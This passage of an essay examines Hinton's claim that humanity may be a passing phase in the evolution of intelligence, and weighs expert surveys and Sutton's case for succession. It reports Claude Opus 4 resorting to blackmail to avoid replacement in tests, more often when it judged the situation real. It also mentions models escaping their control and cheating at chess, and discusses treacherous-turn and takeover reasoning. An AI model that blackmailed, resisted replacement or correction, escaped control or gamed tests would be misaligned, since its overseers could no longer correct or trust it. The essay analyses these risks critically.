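In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. This makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as playing along with an obvious fiction. It also makes a model's good behaviour in a test less reassuring if the model recognises the test.

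Some models still resorted to blackmail, though less often, after reading that their replacement would pursue the same goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict this, because Omohundro's chess robot would have little reason to resist being replaced by another that would play the same chess. The models may have been imitating the many stories about machines that refuse to die. That would be a different problem from the one Hinton describes, and possibly easier to train away.

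*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. By August 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had published reports of models occasionally escaping their control, as Buntz (2026) notes in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*. Hinton called such cases "scary". They show AI doing things that nobody intended, but a model may break out of a closed test environment simply to finish its task. Models have broken rules for much smaller stakes, as in a study mentioned by Rogelberg (2025) in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, where they cheated at chess.

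### Running the power stations

Hinton has remarked that AI might keep people around to run the power stations, but it would need them for much more than that. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and replacement chips. Chips come from factories that depend on very pure materials, specialised machines and the engineers who repair them. Other people mine the metals, drive the lorries and mend the power lines. To do without us, AI would need robots that could do all of this and also build and repair more robots.

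Nobody has built anything close to that. Some solar farms and hydroelectric stations run for long periods with nobody on site, and chip factories move silicon automatically, but people still do the repairs when something breaks. Suppose an AI had unlimited electricity but no spare parts. If 5% of its computers failed each year, half would be gone within 14 years. In practice, the power would probably fail much sooner.

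This dependence gives a machine a reason to keep people alive even if it doesn't care about them. But the machine could still take control and run an economy in which people did the physical work. The dependence would also end if robots became good enough, and more intelligent AI would presumably speed up robotics research. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates with people only to serve its goal would turn on them once it expected to do better without them. Nobody knows how long machines would depend on people, and Hinton said only "for a while".

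Even if machines no longer needed us, they would have to have a reason to get rid of us. When cars replaced horses on the roads, the number of horses fell sharply, but there are still millions. Bostrom suggests that a machine might get rid of people because they threaten its plans or because they are made of matter it could use for something else. The first reason seems more plausible early on, when people could still switch the machine off. The second depends on the machine having a goal with no natural stopping point. Neither would matter much to a machine that cared about us, because it would have a reason to leave us alone even if we were in its way.

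### AI as a mother

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed building such a machine. He said he knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother. That December, he told Zhao that evolution had done a great deal to make mothers responsive. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she cares what happens to it. Hinton wants developers to build something equivalent into AI, so that it cares more about people than about itself. He has no detailed method, but he thinks they should choose training data more carefully, just as he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers.

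A superintelligent AI might be able to rewrite its own code, including the part that makes it care about people. Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to change that part. He said most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts because they know the baby would suffer. Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued more generally that an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. In Omohundro's example, an AI that loves books has good reason to reject a change that would make it burn them.

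The same reasoning implies that mistakes would be hard to fix. If developers instilled a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, the AI would resist attempts to correct it as firmly as attempts to corrupt it. Bostrom also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals because others will cooperate only if it does. According to Rogelberg, Hinton claimed only that "most of them" would keep the instinct. Hinton relies on the other AI mothers to restrain a rogue one, which requires the caring systems to be stronger than the rogue.

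LeCun called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. LeCun wants to hard-wire AI so that it can only pursue the objectives people give it, within guardrails such as empathy and "Don't run people over". He also lists subservience to humans as a guardrail, whereas Hinton thinks it is hopeless to keep a much smarter machine subservient.

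The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the idea that developers are creating beings. Lichtenberg quotes him as calling language models "interactive fiction" trained to predict what real beings would say. If he is right, they can't care about us as a mother does. It might be enough for safety if they reliably acted as if they cared, but the blackmail tests show how much a model's behaviour can change with its circumstances.

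Hinton's own arguments raise more serious difficulties for maternal AI. He is sceptical of aligning AI with human values because people's values conflict, and he compares the task to drawing a line parallel to two lines at right angles. A maternal AI would face the same problem, since it would have to care for eight billion people who disagree about what is good for them. His argument about competition also suggests that companies will neglect maternal AI, and he complains that they are already doing so. Evolution favoured maternal care because children carry their mothers' genes. An AI would get no such advantage from looking after us, so laws or customers would have to provide one.

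Even if the plan worked, it would do more to prevent extinction than succession. Hinton said at Ai4, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," but a parent also takes charge, and a baby who can get its mother out of bed at night still doesn't decide where the family lives.

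## What other researchers think, and whether replacement would be bad

Hinton personally estimates the existential risk at above 50%, but he quotes a lower figure to account for colleagues who worry less. Surveys give a rough idea of how much less those colleagues worry.

### What AI researchers told surveys

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of its kind. In October 2023 they emailed about 18,500 people who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. They kept the invitation vague so it wouldn't mainly attract people with strong views on the subject, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

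Some respondents gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each saw one of three versions of the question:

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

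The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could wipe out humanity, so it can't be more probable than all of them combined, yet its median is twice the median for all of them. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the 5% includes futures in which everybody lives. A respondent who expected machines to run the world and treat us kindly could reasonably have given almost any probability.

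The survey also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Only "take actions to attain power", a trait Hinton's argument depends on heavily, had a median answer below an even chance.

Two later surveys are poor guides to the whole field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about basic safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning about the risk may make people worry, or people who dismiss the risk may not read about it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered a version of the first question in the table, and the median answer before the event was between 40 and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, so the result may reflect who goes to such events more than how dangerous AI is.

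### How much expert opinion is worth

Nobody gets the kind of feedback about human extinction that a weather forecaster gets about rain. When she puts the chance of rain at 10%, she finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts she knows whether her 10% estimates are reliable.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents know about AI but have no special skill at forecasting, and that some of the forecasts are unstable. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than a similar group had estimated 14 months before. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked the question.

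Averaging many poor guesses can produce a good one if the errors cancel out, but that is less likely when the people guessing have read the same papers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of the chance of "doom" range from almost zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and that people mean different things by the word.

So the median of 5% doesn't measure the risk itself. But the survey does show that Hinton's worry isn't fringe, since 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Most were still optimistic, with 68% thinking good outcomes more likely than bad.

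### Bengio's support and Huang's attack

Yoshua Bengio shares Hinton's alarm, mainly because of how bad the worst outcome would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough, and that losing control of AI could even lead to human extinction. In October 2026, he and Hinton signed an open letter with about 400 scientists. According to Constantin, the signatories want a global organisation to write rules for containing models capable of hacking and to record containment failures.

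The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, is more guarded. It notes that loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. It adds that researchers have only broadly described how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an ordinary virus can't work out why it was deleted and try something else.

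Jensen Huang disagreed more bluntly. On Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026, he said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong," and called the 10 to 20% figure "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang also called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". Hinton answered with his comparison to a bus that might crash, and added that a few years ago people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other, "and it's all happened".

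Huang's "all" is certainly wrong, because Hinton's early bet on neural networks succeeded about as well as it could have. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, recalls that Hinton was promoting neural networks in 1983 against a mainstream that wanted to program machines with explicit symbols.

Huang would have had a stronger argument if he had used the example of radiologists. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train them. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

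He has also erred the other way. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024), a report on his public lecture there that February, says he used to think superintelligence could take up to a century. His record suggests that he predicts the abilities of neural networks well but their timing badly. It gives little indication of whether he can predict what a superintelligence would want.

Huang is right that the figure of 10 to 20% has no scientific basis, and Hinton himself has called it a wild guess, but a figure of zero has no scientific basis either. Huang also told Klein that AI labs should not ship if they lack control, so he and Hinton may agree more about what to do than about what will happen.

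Bengio and Huang were both responding to Hinton's warnings in general. Neither took up the remark about a "passing phase".

### The objection from present harms

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes the survey by Grace and colleagues, reports a different complaint. Critics say that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from the harm AI already does through discrimination, invasions of privacy and damage to workers' rights. They object to what people focus on, so they could be right even if Hinton's forecast is correct.

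Hinton does talk about present harms. *We might be doomed, but it's not a new idea* (Lofthouse, 2024) lists the dangers he covered in the Oxford lecture: faked voices and videos, job losses, mass surveillance, autonomous weapons, cybercrime, engineered pandemics and discrimination. He thought bias would be a huge problem that people could partly fix. He ranked takeover above all of these, and what he told The Guardian in 2026 would justify the ranking: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance."

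That is a good reason to work on takeover early, but it doesn't help someone a biased program has just turned down for a loan. A government could work on both problems.

### Beings or prediction tools

Hinton's talk in New York in May 2026 set off an argument among cognitive scientists over whether AI systems are new entities or tools for prediction, according to the Taiwanese report *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (TechNews, 2026). Gary Marcus's description of language models as "interactive fiction" fits the view that they are tools. Hinton firmly believes they are new entities, and told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, "I believe they're already conscious."

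In the abstract of his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings*, Hinton dismisses as "crazy" the idea that language models are just "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. He argues that most people have a completely wrong theory of subjective experience. If he is right, that would remove one reason for denying that machines have experiences, but he would still need a reason to think they do.

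Whether machines are conscious matters less for how dangerous they are than for whether replacement would be bad. A chess program can beat you whether or not it is conscious. But a world without people would still contain someone for whom things could go well or badly if the machines were conscious, and might contain nobody if they weren't. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, includes the argument that value may depend on consciousness, so a world that had lost every conscious mind would be worthless.

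### Earlier predictions of succession

People have expected machines to succeed us since long before computers existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors, and that we would become to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

Alan Turing took up Butler's idea in a 1951 talk. He thought machines would soon outstrip us once they had started to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing had sketched Hinton's two favourite advantages of digital intelligence, immortality and shared learning.

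In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our descendants and looked forward to their inheriting the future.

### Sutton's case for welcoming succession

The best-known defender of Moravec's attitude today is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

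1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because he counts people who have enhanced themselves with AI among the possible successors. The first step of his argument is also shakier than he thinks. Every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they managed it without a world government. Agreement on AI is harder, since AI offers far more money and power than those chemicals did, but the lack of a single authority doesn't make it impossible.

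The fourth step is close to Hinton's own view. It isn't true among people, since the cleverest mostly don't own or govern very much. But the differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the gap that Sutton and Hinton expect between people and AI.

Even if succession is inevitable, it could still be terrible, and Sutton accepts that some versions would be. He welcomes succession for reasons other than its inevitability. He thinks understanding intelligence would be a triumph for a species that has tried to understand itself for thousands of years. He also takes what he calls the point of view of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars, planets and life, and now to designed things. Animals and people copy themselves without knowing how they work, whereas a designed mind could understand and improve its own design. He says we can choose whether to regard such minds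 as our offspring. In the abstract of his UCLA talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton also made a moral argument at a Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, reports that Sutton thought it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves and suggested that some might be more like citizens. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this and added that history has "virtually zero" cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. People have wiped out many species by hunting them or taking their land, without any ill will, though his claim may be true of deliberate extermination.

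### What people now living could reply

Patel accepted all four steps of the argument but still wasn't reassured. He pointed out that future Nazis would be human too, and we wouldn't want to hand power to them. Sutton answered that he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is pretty bad. Patel replied that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have said the same, and the change that followed was the Bolshevik Revolution. He wanted people to give AI good values, much as parents do with their children even though they can't plan their careers.

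Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give AI. But he suggested that any change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", and called this very important.

That principle gives people alive today their best reply. A company that builds our successors has not asked the world's eight billion people whether they want successors. If succession means that people die or lose control of their lives, it can't be voluntary for those who object, however good the successors are. Sutton is right that most people have never had much influence over who controls the atom bombs, but most would probably like more influence rather than less.

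The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* defends the broader principle that whether we should give the future moral worth depends on whether we find it recognisably human. It argues that the further civilisations depart from people as they are now, the less able we are to judge them. But being unable to judge a future doesn't make it worthless, just as our own civilisation isn't worthless because a Neanderthal would have found much of it baffling.

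People alive today can reasonably object to being replaced without showing that a machine civilisation would be worthless. Even if someone would make better use of your house than you do, they aren't entitled to throw you out.

### What Hinton thinks about being replaced

A Financial Times column on Hinton's Oxford lecture reports that he answered its title question, whether digital intelligence will replace biological intelligence, with "almost certainly, yes". But he thought people should try to stay around, and he rejected the view, common among some West Coast technologists, that it is "racist" to put our own species ahead of electronic intelligence.

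Hinton didn't base his objection to replacement on humans being better than machines. In the same lecture, he said that digital intelligence is immortal and did not evolve, which should make it less prone to religion and wars. He also can't object that a world of machines would lack consciousness, since he believes they are already conscious. He can still object that replacement would be bad for humans. Sutton would call that human-centric, and Hinton seems comfortable with that.

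Hinton does not object to machines being cleverer than people. TechNews reports that he compared AI's arrival to the revolutions of Copernicus and Darwin, both of which made humanity look less special. According to Sina's Chinese summary, *AI教父辛顿：AI已经具备意识 人类若不友好相处就完了* (2026), he told The Daily Telegraph in October 2026 that people must get along with AI or "we're done for". That month he also repeated his call for AI that cares about people, though EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that he questioned whether the caring would last once systems could rewrite their own code.

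### Whether evolution has a direction

A "phase" is normally part of a sequence, as adolescence is part of growing up. Calling humanity a phase in the evolution of intelligence can suggest that evolution was heading toward something more intelligent.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more offspring in a particular environment, and intelligence often isn't one of them. Fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes, many parasites are simpler than their ancestors, and bacteria have thrived for over three billion years without a brain. Nothing in biology requires a species like ours to appear, or to give way to a more intelligent one.

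Hinton's claim doesn't depend on this implication. He said that digital intelligence does not evolve, so "evolution" in his remark must mean something like "history". The history of AI does have a direction, because companies are trying to build more intelligent machines. In the successor argument in *Why They Disagree*, AI matches people's abilities, people stop being necessary, and AI that can copy itself and operate independently takes over the dominant role. Each of these steps could be false, but none of them requires evolution to have a direction.

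The claim no longer makes replacement seem inevitable, and this matters. An hour before Hinton spoke at Oxford, the historian Sadiah Qureshi lectured nearby on the idea of extinction. Lofthouse recounts her argument that the discovery of fossils made extinction look like a natural event, and that European colonists then described the disappearance of indigenous peoples as "natural" too, although settlers were killing and persecuting them. If AI ever replaces us, it will likewise be because particular people built it and others let them. Hinton ended his lecture by warning that "no one will turn it off", but he also called for far more researchers to work on guiding AI, which would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed.
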